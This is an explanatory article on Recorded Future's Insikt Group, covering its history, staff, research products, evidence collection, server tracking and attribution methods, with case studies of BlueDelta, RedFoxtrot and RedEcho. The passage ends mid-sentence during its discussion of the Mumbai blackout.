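# The Insikt Group, Recorded Future's threat research unit, and its methods

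## What is the Insikt Group, and who works there?

The Insikt Group is the research division of Recorded Future, a Boston company that sells threat intelligence, which is analysed information about who attacks computer systems or public debate, how, and against whom. Recorded Future set up the group in 2017 and named it after the Swedish word for "insight". Its analysts follow hackers who work for governments, criminals who steal data or money, and networks that spread propaganda under false names. They write mainly for Recorded Future's customers, and the company makes some of their work public. Mastercard has owned Recorded Future since December 2024.

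Some terms recur throughout this work. A state-linked actor is a group that analysts judge to work for a government or in its interest. A persistent hacking group of this kind is called an advanced persistent threat (APT). An actor's tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs) are its usual ways of working, such as the sort of email it sends to get into a network. Its infrastructure is the set of servers, domains, certificates and accounts that an operation runs on. Analysts are especially interested in command-and-control servers, which an attacker uses to direct infected machines and receive stolen data. An influence operation is an effort to shape opinion by hiding who is speaking. Large language models (LLMs) are AI systems that generate text or code in response to written instructions, called prompts. Both the attackers and the analysts now use them.

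### What a threat-intelligence company sells

A bank's security staff can watch the bank's own network, but they cannot easily see the criminal forum where someone is offering the bank's passwords, or the server that a hacking group rented last week for its next operation. Threat-intelligence companies gather information from such places and sell access to it. Axios' *Threat intel firm Recorded Future sells for $780 million* (2019) describes the business as analyzing technical and human-sourced data to give each customer advice it can act on. Fortune (2021) wrote that Recorded Future aimed to do for cybersecurity what Bloomberg does for financial information on Wall Street. Customers subscribe to a software platform where they can search, receive alerts, and read profile pages on particular hacking groups, internet addresses and files.

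Software does most of the collecting, but Recorded Future says this produces very long lists of suspicious addresses and files, with little to show a customer who is behind them or whether they matter. *Where Expertise Meets Algorithm*, the company's 2026 article about the group, credits the analysts with insights that automated systems might miss, because they know the adversaries and the politics around them. This is a sales argument, but a sensible one. A program can notice that two servers share a certificate, but working out what the link means usually takes someone who has followed the group that rented the servers.

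Analysts also bring in business more directly. Customers can buy their time, and their published findings bring the company press coverage. Recorded Future's *Threat Intelligence Analyst*, a job advertisement from late 2026, lists customer briefings and media engagements as duties alongside research.

### From start-up to Mastercard subsidiary

Christopher Ahlberg filed Recorded Future's first patent in 2007 and launched the company in 2009 with Staffan Truvé, his former professor. According to the timeline in Recorded Future's *Our Story*, the first outside money came that year from Google Ventures and In-Q-Tel. These were the investment arms of Google and the CIA, according to PRI's *CIA and Google invest in web monitoring company* (2010). The product was broader then, monitoring text and activity on the web in real time to spot early trends and trying to model what would happen next. In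 2014 the company added material from the dark web, the part of the internet that people reach through anonymising software, and by February 2017 it was combining open, dark-web and technical sources.

Three months later, on 10 May, Recorded Future (2017) announced the Insikt Group. It put Levi Gundert, a former member of the United States Secret Service, in charge and assigned the group to find threats proactively and report them to customers. That November, Recorded Future (2017) began selling reports on request and weekly briefings, and said that its analysts' notes appeared in more than 3,000 of the platform's profile pages.

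In May 2019 the investment firm Insight Partners, which already held a minority stake in Recorded Future, took control of the company. Axios reported that it paid $780 million for a majority share, the highest price anyone had paid for a threat-intelligence firm. Insight Partners (2019) instead valued the whole company at more than $780 million, which is probably the more reliable account because it comes from the buyer. Before the deal, Recorded Future had raised only $58 million in five rounds.

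By March 2021, Fortune reported, Recorded Future had about 550 employees, close to $150 million in sales, and customers that included US Cyber Command, Verizon and the clothing chain Gap. That month it bought Gemini Advisory, a firm of nearly 30 people that tracked fraud on the dark web for banks, payment processors and retailers. That purchase makes Mastercard's later acquisition of Recorded Future less surprising. On 12 September 2024, Mastercard announced an agreement to buy the company from Insight Partners for $2.65 billion, and said the company had more than 1,900 clients in 75 countries, including 45 national governments (Mastercard, 2024). Mastercard completed the purchase on 20 December (Mastercard, 2024), though the takeover is sometimes dated to September.

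Figures about customers come from the company and its owners, and they are not always consistent. In 2017 Recorded Future claimed that 86% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used its product every day. In 2024 Mastercard said that "over 50%" of the Fortune 100 were clients. The two companies may have counted differently, for instance by including or excluding free users.

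Two days before the Mastercard purchase closed, Russia's Prosecutor General declared Recorded Future an "undesirable" organisation. The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the company was accused of involvement in cyberattacks against Russia and of actively cooperating with the CIA and other intelligence services. Russia introduced the label in 2015 and has used it mostly against campaign groups and news organisations. The label bars the company from operating in Russia or dealing with Russian companies and individuals, according to Dark Reading's *Recorded Future*. Recorded Future was apparently the first information-security company given the label, and Ahlberg, then chief executive, was delighted, according to CyberScoop's *Russia bans cybersecurity company Recorded Future*.

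Some of Recorded Future's ties to Western governments were never secret. Besides the In-Q-Tel money and the contract with US Cyber Command, the company signed a memorandum with Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation in December 2022 on protecting critical infrastructure. These ties don't amount to taking part in cyberattacks, which is a far more serious charge, but they do place the company and its research group on one side of the conflicts the group reports on.

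### Staff and teams

The launch announcement listed six areas in which the group had specialists:

- geopolitical developments and the underground economy
- Russia and Eastern Europe
- the Asia-Pacific region
- malicious code and incident response
- intrusion detection and analysis
- security in the financial industry

Half of that list is about regions, politics and markets, and the company recruited to match, hiring linguists alongside security researchers. Later in 2017 it described the group as a team with experience from the National Security Agency, the CIA and the Secret Service. Recorded Future's *Threat Analyst Insights* (2018), written by an analyst, describes the colleagues who answered customers' requests: some had been linguists or technical analysts, and others had served in the military or worked in intelligence. The company's current descriptions add police work to government,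 military and intelligence backgrounds. All these accounts come from the company, and the overall mix is harder to check than individual careers like Gundert's.

Language skills are easier to confirm, because the company has to ask for them when it hires. Recorded Future's *Senior Threat Intelligence Analyst*, a late 2026 advertisement for a post on the Advanced Cybercrime and Engagements Team, requires professional-level Russian. That team works on criminal forums and marketplaces, and sometimes talks to the criminals there. For the analyst post on the Threat Research & Analysis team, which tracks state-linked and criminal hackers, the company preferred candidates who knew Arabic, Turkish or Persian.

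For both advertised posts, the company also wants people skilled with LLMs, a technology whose misuse the group investigates. Applicants for the cybercrime post must regularly use tools such as Claude or ChatGPT in their own research and writing, and be able to fact-check the output. For the other post, the company wants people who can automate "busy work" while a human keeps checking the results.

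A third team, called Reversing, Emulation and Testing, takes malicious software apart. Recorded Future placed it within Insikt's Technical Analysis team in a 2025 advertisement for a principal researcher. Reverse engineering means working out what a program does from the finished file, without its source code. Emulation means building software that imitates part of an attacker's system, and the company uses it to track malicious campaigns and networks. The staff also write tools to extract useful details from malicious files, and they support colleagues following a particular hacking group.

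Recorded Future's *An Inside Look at How Insikt Group Produces Leading Threat Research*, from about 2019, divides Insikt into an analyst-on-demand service, which answers customers' questions, and a threat research team, which chooses its own subjects. The company's *About Threat Research Reports* instead lists the on-demand service separately and keeps the name Insikt for the self-directed researchers. An outsider therefore cannot always tell whether "Insikt" means everyone who writes intelligence at the company or only some of them.

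Partly because of that uncertainty, it is hard to give a headcount. Recorded Future advertises "1,000+ intelligence professionals", but that number covers the whole company, and there appears to be no public figure for Insikt alone. It is also unclear who runs the group today. Maggie McDaniel was its vice president around 2019. Gundert, its first head, is now the company's Chief Security & Intelligence Officer, according to Cybercrime Magazine's *Recorded Future* (2026). Justin Grosfelt has managed the malware reversing team. Recorded Future's *Public Sector Intelligence Forum Agenda*, for an event in February 2026, lists David Carver as Director of Research on Request, a title that sounds like the on-demand service. Colin Mahony joined the company as president in 2023 and became chief executive in September 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *The Security Interviews* (2025). Ahlberg has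 stayed on as head of intelligence and cyber strategy.

### What the group writes, and who may read it

The group's shortest products are alerts, called "flash reports" and "threat leads", on something that has just appeared. Profiles of a hacking group or a piece of malware are longer, and analyses of a campaign or a trend are longer still. The group also writes country risk updates and political forecasts that may have little to do with computers. In April 2026, for example, Recorded Future's *Insikt Group® Research* featured a study of Venezuela after the American operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, with sections on the acting president's rivals, a new oil law and the prospect of elections. The group publishes a separate line of reports on payment fraud, including alerts about stolen card data.

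The group also produces detection rules, which are meant for machines to read. A YARA rule describes patterns in a file so that a scanner can flag any file that matches. Snort rules do the same for network traffic, and Sigma rules for logs of computer activity. The group bundles new rules with a technical report on one malware family or actor and calls the result a hunting package. In its 2025 service catalogue, Recorded Future priced a hunting package at three to five credits, which customers bought in advance to spend on services. For three credits or more, its analysts would also try to acquire data that a criminal was offering.

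Around 2019 the company told customers to expect notes every day, a post on the main threat leads every week, one or two profiles a week, and a deeper study every six to eight weeks. Some of the deeper work was planned, some grew out of things analysts stumbled on, and some responded to the news. The company chose subjects based on analysts' expertise, customers' needs, and gaps in the industry's knowledge where it thought it could stand out. Most of the research concerned China, North Korea, Russia and Iran, which Recorded Future regarded as the top threats to cybersecurity. Coverage has since widened. A long public report published by Recorded Future (2026) in February 2026 covers competition between states, organised cybercrime, and the propaganda networks active in conflicts such as those between India and Pakistan and between Thailand and Cambodia.

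Customers see the research first and in full. Recorded Future then publishes a selection on its public blog. Reports commissioned by one customer go only to that customer at first, and the company later shares redacted parts with other clients where it thinks this appropriate. Only customers get continuous coverage of events, according to Recorded Future's *About Insikt Group*. Outsiders cannot see the unpublished research, so they cannot judge how typical the public reports are.

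Some of the work behind a single report may be public and the rest reserved for customers. Recorded Future's public review of software flaws for October 2026 covered 82 vulnerabilities in the products of 51 vendors. Insikt had also written templates for Nuclei, a scanning tool, that check whether a system has some of these flaws, but the templates were available only to customers, inside the platform.

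### The commercial interest

All of Insikt's research goes into the product Recorded Future sells, as the company said on the day it launched the group. The company also credits the analysts with shaping the product's development. The public reports bring in potential customers, and some reports recommend the product outright. In a report on violent extremism, for example, Recorded Future assesses which organisations face the highest risk of attack, then advises readers that threat intelligence can help them, "including features within the Recorded Future Intelligence Operations Platform". In *Don't Act in Isolation*, a sponsored article for Infosecurity Magazine, Grosfelt argues that security teams miss the wider picture when they examine malicious files one at a time, then offers the company's own database as an example of a solution.

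Recorded Future also says that it publishes to advance knowledge across the security industry, and that its public posts often include details of how to replicate the findings. The second claim carries more weight because other people can test it. If a report lists the addresses of an attacker's servers, a defender who isn't a Recorded Future customer can search their own network records for those addresses, and a rival firm can compare them with its own data.

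Recorded Future sells intelligence, so it has a good deal to lose if it is caught publishing errors, such as a wrong list of servers. Its motive to sell is more likely to affect which subjects the Insikt Group picks, how alarming the group makes them sound, and what it tells readers to do about them. A reader can reasonably trust a report's list of servers more than its advice on what to buy.

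## How does it collect evidence and follow hackers and criminals?

The Insikt Group uses public web pages, forums and marketplaces where criminals do business, and technical data about servers, files and network traffic. Recorded Future says it collects from over 1 million sources and analyses 30 billion network records a day. These figures measure how much it collects, which may be very different from how much is useful. The company also pools detections from its customers' systems, which can expose a campaign that no single customer would recognise.

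### The open web

Much of Insikt's work starts with open sources, which include news, government warnings, social media, public code repositories and other security firms' reports. Of the 82 software flaws in its October 2026 review, 36 came from a US government catalogue of flaws that attackers are exploiting, and 33 came from public reports that Insikt then validated. The other 13 came solely from honeypots, which are decoy machines that researchers leave exposed to record attacks.

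Open sources repeat one another, however, and ten articles that copy one claim are still only one source. Recorded Future (2026) warned in September that on a single day, thousands of articles, posts and alerts may mention a subject an analyst follows, and that most of them are commentary, speculation or old news. Early versions of the company's AI agents gave open-web material about as much weight as the company's own intelligence and produced generic answers. The answers improved once the developers made the agents favour analysts' notes.

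Governments can also make open sources scarcer. In October 2026, Insikt concluded that Russia's internet restrictions were reducing the amount of good public information about the country's politics and economy.

### Criminal forums and marketplaces

Criminals need customers and partners, so they advertise on forums. Analysts who can get into these forums may find stolen passwords, offers of access to a company's network, or a new gang looking for recruits, sometimes before an attack happens. But a listing is weak evidence of what will happen next, and Recorded Future points out that a password for sale doesn't prove a ransomware attack will follow.

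Sellers also have a strong incentive to exaggerate. In August 2026 Insikt found a forum post by AtlasCore, a Russian-language "traffer team", or crew that supplies scam websites and pays affiliates to bring in victims. AtlasCore and two similar teams ran fake prediction markets, imitating the sites where people bet on news events. AtlasCore's Telegram posts listed about $10.97 million in deposits between 2 May and 18 September 2026, and a second team advertised turnover of about $2.4 million a quarter. Insikt published both figures as unverified, which was sensible because the teams were trying to attract affiliates. It had firmer evidence of how the scams worked from the third team's code, which contained controls for forcing losses and a choice of pretexts for refusing withdrawals. The analysts also identified over 100 domains and subdomains that the three teams or their affiliates used.

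Language skills help Insikt study places such as Chinese-language "guarantee" marketplaces, which are trading communities on the messaging app Telegram where vendors typically put down a deposit in cryptocurrency. They became popular from about 2021, and a typical one has hundreds or thousands of vendors, who offer stolen data, SIM cards, money laundering and much else. In September 2026 Insikt published a study of one vendor, Tajin Group, whose name means "stepping on gold". The analysts learned which payment platforms Tajin tested bank cards on, what it thought of its competitors, and that it no longer trusted its previous card suppliers, very little of which would have shown up in server data.

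Knowing the marketplaces' rules also helped. Vendors are typically allowed to use only one at a time, so Tajin was following the rules when it stopped trading on Dabai Guarantee in April 2026 and appeared on Xinbi Guarantee around May. Someone watching only Dabai might have concluded that the group had closed.

Tajin's channel claimed a deposit of 208,848 Tether, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, while most vendors deposit between a few hundred and a thousand. Insikt took this as a sign of a large operation. But the figure comes from the vendor's own channel, so it warrants some of the same caution as the scam teams' takings. Identifying the people behind the accounts is even harder, because Tajin's operators had bought and sold at least 100 Telegram usernames and several anonymous phone numbers.

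### Technical data and network traffic

An attacker usually has to rent or hijack a server, and often registers a domain name too. Each step can leave a record. Registration data show when someone created a domain and through which company. The same certificate, a file that lets a website encrypt its connections, may appear on several servers. Scanners connect to machines across the internet and record how they respond. A malware sample often contains the address of the server it reports to.

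These records are harder to fake than a boast on a forum, but they don't identify the person using a machine. They also go out of date, because an attacker can abandon an internet address that then passes to an innocent customer. Many unrelated websites can share a server, so an analyst who treats two domains at the same address as proof of a connection could accuse the wrong people.

Network traffic analysis, the study of records showing which machines communicate with each other, is the source that outsiders can least reproduce. If a computer in a ministry keeps contacting a known command-and-control server, it is probably infected. Recorded Future says it gathers traffic data from over 200 points of presence, locations where it can observe part of the internet's traffic. Together these cover far less than the whole internet, so an infected organisation whose traffic takes another route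 may never appear in the data. An absence of victims in a country or industry therefore proves little. The records are also proprietary, so outside researchers cannot recount the victims in them.

Even when a victim appears, the analysts start with only an internet address. In Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), an annual survey of malicious servers, Insikt located victims in about 200 countries by mapping addresses to places. The United States had around 88% of the North American victims but only about half the region's population. Insikt suggested several reasons, including the country's wealth and its hosting of services for organisations elsewhere. Some of the victims counted as American may therefore be foreign organisations that rent American servers. Proxies, which relay traffic through another machine, also distort the map, as does Insikt's choice of which malware to track.

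### Tracking servers step by step

The tracking itself usually goes roughly like this:

1. Analysts find something distinctive about a malicious server, such as an unusual configuration or the text it returns when a scanner connects.
2. They search for other servers with the same trait. For fake websites, the company's software compares the structure of pages, because attackers often reuse one template across dozens of domains with unrelated names.
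3. They map the layers. The server that an infected computer contacts may only be a relay, and traffic records can help show which machines stand behind it.
4. They keep searching as the attacker adds or changes servers. The company runs automated checks every day and says it can detect some servers before the attacker activates them.
5. They look for machines that communicate with the command-and-control servers, then try to identify the organisations that own them.

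A mistake in the first step carries through to the later ones, and the easiest mistake is to confuse a tool with its user. Cobalt Strike, for example, is a commercial program for testing a company's defences, but attackers also use it widely. Its adjustable profiles disguise its traffic. In 2025 about half of the Cobalt Strike servers using such a profile imitated jQuery, a piece of code found on millions of ordinary websites. Criminals and several hacking groups linked to China use that profile. An analyst who finds it can infer that someone is probably running Cobalt Strike, but that person could even be a legitimate tester. Recorded Future found victim organisations in 82 countries communicating with servers that used the jQuery profile, so the profile is very weak evidence that any one group is responsible.

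When analysts have better traits to compare, they can separate activity that looks like a single campaign. Insikt identified five clusters of activity by TAG-144, also called Blind Eagle, against Colombian government institutions. It has also used traffic records to identify victims of GrayCharlie, a group that works through compromised WordPress websites.

Attackers sometimes leave their servers exposed. In October 2026 Recorded Future described servers with folders that anyone could browse, belonging to TAG-217, an actor linked to attacks on South Korean financial institutions. The analysts found tools for stealing cryptocurrency wallet files, and evidence that the actor had been testing its servers in August, weeks before the banking attacks became public. Exposed servers also helped Insikt and Cisco's research team, Talos, in their joint study that month of TAG-193, which spies on governments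 in Central Asia. Joint work is useful because the two companies collect different data and can test each other's conclusions.

### BlueDelta's Headlace campaign

BlueDelta is Insikt's name for a hacking group it attributes to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Other researchers call the group APT28 or Fancy Bear. Recorded Future's *GRU’s BlueDelta Targets Key Networks in Europe with Multi-Phase Espionage Campaigns* (2024) traces the servers the group used to deliver Headlace, a program for stealing information, in three phases between April and December 2023.

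The attack began with an email containing a link to a script on a free internet service. The script passed the visitor through a chain of pages that checked the browser, the operating system and the country of the internet address. Visitors who passed the checks received a malicious file, while the rest received a harmless file and landed on Microsoft's msn.com. The checks limited the attack to the intended countries and kept out sandboxes, the isolated test machines on which security firms open suspicious files.

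Insikt could connect the phases because BlueDelta reused its code. In late September 2023, BlueDelta moved the first script to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, under two account names that imitated Windows updates. Both accounts held the same script, which differed from the earlier version only in one label in the web address, "id" instead of "q". In October, BlueDelta moved again to InfinityFree, a free host, where Insikt found 27 new first-stage domains. Many followed the same naming habits, and a few differed by a single letter. Anyone can get a free address on InfinityFree, so the shared host meant very little by itself. Insikt based the link on the code, the sequence of checks and the final files.

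By this third phase, the analysts could see less. BlueDelta had rewritten its filters in PHP, a language that runs on the server, so visitors saw only the output. Insikt assumed that the hidden scripts made much the same checks as before, which is likely but unproven. The server also seemed to send the malicious file only once and give later visitors the harmless copy. Of the fourteen lure archives that Insikt listed from this phase, eleven were harmless.

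While examining the free services that BlueDelta abused, the analysts found eighteen fake login pages for stealing passwords, dating from 2022 to 2024. Some sent the passwords to hacked Ubiquiti routers. The routers' SSH banners, short texts that a machine displays to someone connecting remotely, matched the format in a warning about BlueDelta from the FBI, the National Security Agency and their partners. Another page targeted a Ukrainian state company that trades in military goods, but it loaded some of its images from the website of a different arms trader, Ukrinmash. Insikt judged it highly likely that BlueDelta had first used the page against Ukrinmash and then forgotten to change the images. The analysts also found a separate page that targeted Ukrinmash directly.

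Insikt counted thirteen target countries from the country checks and the login pages. Ukraine accounted for 40% of the activity and Türkiye for 10%. These figures show whom BlueDelta targeted, not how many people it compromised.

Outsiders can check much of this case. Recorded Future published the domains and the files' hashes, digital fingerprints that let a defender recognise an exact copy. Proofpoint and IBM had described Headlace attacks in December 2023, and Google and the security firm Sekoia had already attributed some of the login pages to the same group. The Headlace findings are therefore better supported than a victim count that relies on private traffic records.

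BlueDelta has continued to use this method. In August 2026 Recorded Future reported that the group had used a related program, HOOKEDGE, against defence manufacturers and diplomatic organisations in Romania, Spain and Türkiye between late September 2025 and early April 2026. HOOKEDGE shares a lot of code with Headlace. BlueDelta ran it through the free version of a single web service, webhook.site, and kept revising it, probably in part because the service had cut its free allowance. Another research team, Lab52, has described similar activity.

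### The infostealer market after a police operation

Criminal markets involve far more servers than a spying campaign, so Insikt tends to track them using counts. Infostealers are programs that copy passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets from infected computers. Most developers of the leading infostealers rent them to other criminals, called affiliates.

On 13 May 2025 Microsoft and police and justice agencies in the United States, Europe and Japan took action against LummaC2, the most common infostealer. Its operators had usually hidden its servers behind Cloudflare, which relays traffic for millions of legitimate sites. Afterwards they shifted to hosting companies that Insikt suspects of enabling crime, and by late 2025 they at times appeared to use nothing else. LummaC2 still accounted for more than 35% of the infostealer command-and-control servers that Recorded Future detected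 in 2025, though that figure includes more than four months before the operation.

Competitors also gained. Rhadamanthys rose from about 5% of the servers in 2024 to around 30% in 2025, then fell sharply after police acted against it in November. Insikt nevertheless called a third program, Vidar, the clear winner. Vidar ranked only third by command-and-control servers, but it had more than 40% of the management panels, the web pages where criminals control their infections.

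The reasons for a change are harder to establish than the change itself. Meduza, the leader in 2024, fell from over 40% of panels to about 5%, and Insikt suggested that the arrest of three suspected developers in Russia might have contributed. But the arrests came in late October 2025, too late to explain most of a fall measured over the full year. Insikt also keeps adding malware families and improving its searches, and it warns that this makes comparisons between years imperfect. It found 89% more management panels in 2025 than in 2024, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the increase came from new crime and how much from better searching.

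The market for loaders, programs that install other malware, was just as unstable. After an international police operation in 2024, old loaders declined and new ones appeared, including CastleLoader, which Insikt attributes to a group it calls GrayBravo.

Insikt has also investigated individual LummaC2 affiliates. Many of them rented proxies to hide their location, and by 2025 LummaC2 let them send their own traffic through computers they had infected. An address that looks like an attacker's may therefore belong to a victim. In one case, the analysts linked an affiliate's identifier in the malware's build to the name "blackowl23", which had been active on at least five criminal forums in 2022 and 2023. The same affiliate used internet addresses tied to Ngioweb, a network of hijacked machines. The forum name gave the analysts two years of criminal history to compare with the server evidence,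 although such names can change hands.

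## How does it decide who is behind an attack?

Attribution is a reasoned judgement about who is responsible for an activity. Analysts first ask whether the same people carried out two intrusions. Then they ask which country those people work for, and sometimes which agency or military unit. Insikt has published rules for grouping intrusions and for naming a country, but it handles links to particular agencies case by case. It has a separate framework for propaganda networks such as CopyCop.

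### From a cluster to a named group

The rules rest on the Diamond Model, which Sergio Caltagirone, Andrew Pendergast and Christopher Betz published in 2013. It describes an intrusion by four linked elements, drawn as the corners of a diamond:

- the adversary, meaning the people responsible
- their capability, such as a piece of malware
- the infrastructure they use
- the victim

An analyst who knows one corner can often follow the links to another, such as from a malicious server to its victims. The adversary is usually the hardest corner to identify, because attackers leave software and servers behind but rarely reveal their names.

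Recorded Future describes two tiers of groups in a white paper on its naming system, which includes figures from April 2023. Analysts can open a threat activity group, or TAG, once they have enough evidence on at least two corners. They use this label when they know little about a group, cannot match it to an existing one, or cannot tie it to a country. To turn a TAG into a named group, they need enough evidence to assess its location or national origin with high confidence. The company doesn't define how much evidence is enough for a corner, so an outsider cannot check whether a particular cluster qualified.

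In a hypothetical case, Insikt finds three servers with the same odd configuration, and traffic records show computers in two foreign ministries contacting them every night. The analysts can open a TAG because they have infrastructure and victims, even though they have no malware and don't know who is responsible. Eight months later, one ministry shares an infected file. The program resembles one that several Iranian groups have used, but this is weak evidence because groups share tools. Then an operator forgets to use a proxy and logs in from an address in Tehran. The analysts also find that the email account used to register one of the domains belongs to an employee of an Iranian state contractor. They might now have high confidence in an Iranian origin and promote the TAG to a named group, though they still wouldn't know who had ordered the spying.

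### What the names mean

Since 2018, Insikt has named state-linked groups with a colour from the country's flag and a codeword from the NATO phonetic alphabet. China is Red, Russia is Blue and Iran is Green, so RedAlpha was the first group Insikt named as Chinese. If another country already has the colour, Insikt picks a related shade, such as Burgundy. The name identifies only the country, even when analysts have linked the group to a particular ministry or military unit.

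As of April 2023, Insikt had nine named groups (six Chinese, two Russian and one Iranian) and was tracking over 80 TAGs, most of them unpublished. No newer count appears to be public. The list of named groups has grown since then, because BlueDelta, the Russian group behind Headlace, was not among the nine. Insikt numbers TAGs in sequence and had reached TAG-217 by October 2026. That suggests how many labels it has issued, but some TAGs will have merged, become inactive or become named groups.

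The naming of criminal groups has changed in practice. Under the white paper, a criminal gang that names itself keeps its name, and unnamed gangs are called Gray1, Gray2 and so on. But Recorded Future (2025) wrote about a group called GrayAlpha that June, and later reports covered GrayBravo and GrayCharlie. These names combine Gray with a NATO codeword, just as the names of state-linked groups combine other colours with a codeword.

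GrayBravo's earlier label, TAG-150, also departs from the white paper. The white paper reserves TAGs for state-linked hacking, but Recorded Future's *From CastleLoader to CastleRAT* used TAG-150 for the developer of several criminal malware families. In *GrayBravo's CastleLoader Activity Clusters Target Multiple Industries* (2025), the analysts wrote that they had "decided to classify" TAG-150 as GrayBravo, but did not explain why. National origin cannot have been the test, since the white paper does not tie Gray groups to any geography. The published rules are therefore a poor guide to how a criminal group now qualifies for a name.

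The rules for state-linked groups also seem inconsistent. Recorded Future calls TAGs "country-attribution agnostic", meaning that the label is neutral about the country. Yet the white paper's table lists six public TAGs and identifies four as Chinese, one as Russian and one as Iranian. This would be consistent if the analysts had a view about the country but less than high confidence in it, but the table doesn't include confidence levels. A TAG number means that Insikt hasn't finished its assessment, but Insikt may still accuse a particular government in the report.

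The company has been more cautious in help text reproduced in Comparably's *Recorded Future FAQs*, which says the countries its platform lists for hacking groups are not meant as "a definitive statement of fact". They reflect the consensus or leading hypothesis among security researchers, and the platform can list more than one country for a group when strong hypotheses compete.

### What "likely" means

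Insikt's reports often use words such as "likely" and "almost certainly". The company does not appear to publish its own numerical scale for these words, but it notes in its GrayBravo report that its probability language is consistent with the standard in *ICD 203*, a 2015 directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies.

| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
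|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | about 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | about 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | about 40% to under 50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | about 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | about 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | about 95% to under 100% |

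"Realistic possibility" is a British term meaning that something is slightly less likely than not, though it sounds more likely than that. It has no exact American equivalent.

The 2025 report includes the note about the American standard, but the 2021 reports on RedFoxtrot and RedEcho do not. Applying these percentages to the older reports is therefore a reasonable inference.

A conclusion that depends on several "likely" steps can itself be unlikely. If an argument needs three independent steps to be true, and each has a 70% chance, the chance that all three are true is only about 34%. But separate clues that support the same conclusion can make it more likely than any one of them would alone.

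Recorded Future uses American confidence levels to rate the quality and quantity of the information behind a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is true. For example, someone who has tested a coin thousands of times can have high confidence that its chance of landing heads is 50%. The "high confidence" that Insikt requires before naming a group therefore does not correspond to a specific percentage.

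### RedFoxtrot and the address in Ürümqi

Insikt rarely links hackers to a specific military unit in public, but it did so in Recorded Future's *Threat Activity Group RedFoxtrot Linked to China’s PLA Unit 69010* (June 2021). RedFoxtrot had been active since at least 2014, mostly targeting governments, defence companies and telecoms firms in Central Asia, India and Pakistan. In the six months before the report, Insikt detected intrusions aimed at three Indian aerospace and defence contractors.

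Insikt attributed RedFoxtrot to China partly because of its malware. The group had used Icefog and appeared to have access to ShadowPad, two programs Insikt considered unique to Chinese espionage groups. Its other tools were more widely available. Its targets also fitted the responsibilities of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) command for western China, which covers India, Pakistan and Central Asia.

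The link between RedFoxtrot and Unit 69010 depended on a suspected operator's carelessness online, which let the analysts connect this person to No. 553 Wenquan East Road in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang. The operator's online presence suggested that they lived in the city, were interested in hacking and had a past connection to a PLA communications academy. Court documents placed Unit 69010 at the same address, and the PLA's cyber and information branch had listed it in five procurement notices. Satellite and street images showed a large compound with satellite dishes and a parade area.

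Outsiders can check the link between the address and the unit, because it relies on public documents. But the accusation depends on the link between the hacking and the address, which they cannot check because Insikt withheld the operator's identity. Insikt had good reasons not to name a private individual on suspicion.

An apartment complex and an electronics shop also shared the address. Insikt could not establish whether the apartments belonged to the base, but thought the operator was very unlikely to be connected to either property. It judged that the address "almost certainly" referred to the unit.

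Another clue was a malicious file signed with a digital certificate issued to a research institute that a PLA university had helped set up. Insikt found no other files with that signature, but it didn't know how the hackers had obtained the certificate, and they could have stolen it.

The combined evidence makes it very plausible that RedFoxtrot is Chinese and plausible that it is linked to Unit 69010. It doesn't show that the unit's commanders ordered any particular intrusion, and Insikt kept calling RedFoxtrot a "suspected" state-sponsored group.

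Insikt named RedFoxtrot under an older rule, which is printed at the end of the report. That rule required evidence on at least three corners of the diamond, with at least medium confidence. The 2023 rule requires high confidence about national origin. RedFoxtrot and RedEcho both kept their names, but the white paper does not explain how the evidence on them met the new standard.

### RedEcho and India's power grid

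RedEcho is a better example of how a careful attribution can turn into a much bolder public claim. On 28 February 2021, months after deadly clashes on the border between China and India, Insikt published *China-Linked Group RedEcho Targets the Indian Power Sector Amid Heightened Border Tensions*. The report named ten power organisations and two seaports as suspected victims. Four of the power organisations were among India's five regional load despatch centres, which balance electricity supply and demand.

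The analysts had found a set of servers used to control ShadowPad, then saw Indian machines communicating with them over several months. Some of the servers' domain names imitated those of Indian power companies. The domains also shared a registrar and an uncommon name server, and the same two companies hosted most of the servers. Insikt acknowledged that none of these traits was unique to RedEcho, and relied on the combination.

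At least five Chinese groups were using ShadowPad, so the malware pointed to China but not to one group. Some of the Indian addresses had appeared in an earlier campaign linked to APT41, a group with ties to China's civilian intelligence ministry. But other evidence overlapped with Tonto Team, which researchers have linked to the PLA. Insikt did not think it could assign the campaign to either group, so it created a new name. This was sensible, because the evidence did not support naming the better-known group.

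The hackers' purpose was also uncertain, because traffic records could show communication with a malicious server but not why it took place. Insikt thought the grid offered little economic information worth stealing, and worried that China was securing access it could use later to send a warning or cause disruption. However, The Record, Recorded Future's news site, wrote that analysts considered the activity "likely espionage-related".

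A parliamentary answer from India's Ministry of Power, *Protection of Power Grid from Cyber Attack* (2021), soon supported part of the victim list. In the answer, given on 25 March, the government confirmed cyber incidents at three of the four regional centres and at a power plant on Insikt's list. It also confirmed one at Telangana's state transmission company, which is close to another entry. The answer did not name an attacker.

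The ministry had earlier said that an Indian agency warned in November 2020 of ShadowPad at some control centres, as Deccan Herald reported. A second agency warned of RedEcho by name on 12 February 2021, according to The Quint. The second warning is weak corroboration, because RedEcho was Insikt's own name and Recorded Future had told Indian authorities about its findings before publishing them.

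In its follow-up report, Recorded Future (2022) said that RedEcho had abandoned the exposed servers. The company also referred to the "compromise" of the ten power organisations, a firmer term than the original report's "suspected" intrusions. The Indian answer supports that wording for only some of the ten.

### The Mumbai blackout

On 12 October 2020, a power failure hit much of Mumbai and stopped trains. Indian media later linked it to malware at a load despatch centre. Insikt mentioned the link in its RedEcho report but called it "unsubstantiated".

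The press coverage was less cautious. *China appears to warn India*, a New York Times article by Sanger and Schmall, covered the malware and the blackout together, under a summary that read "It now looks like a warning". The Statesman, summarising the Times account, noted that most of the malware had never been activated and that Recorded Future could not get inside India's power systems. TechTarget's *Chinese threat group 'RedEcho' targeting Indian power grid* reported that the company had no evidence that RedEcho triggered blackouts.

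Indian officials then contradicted one another:

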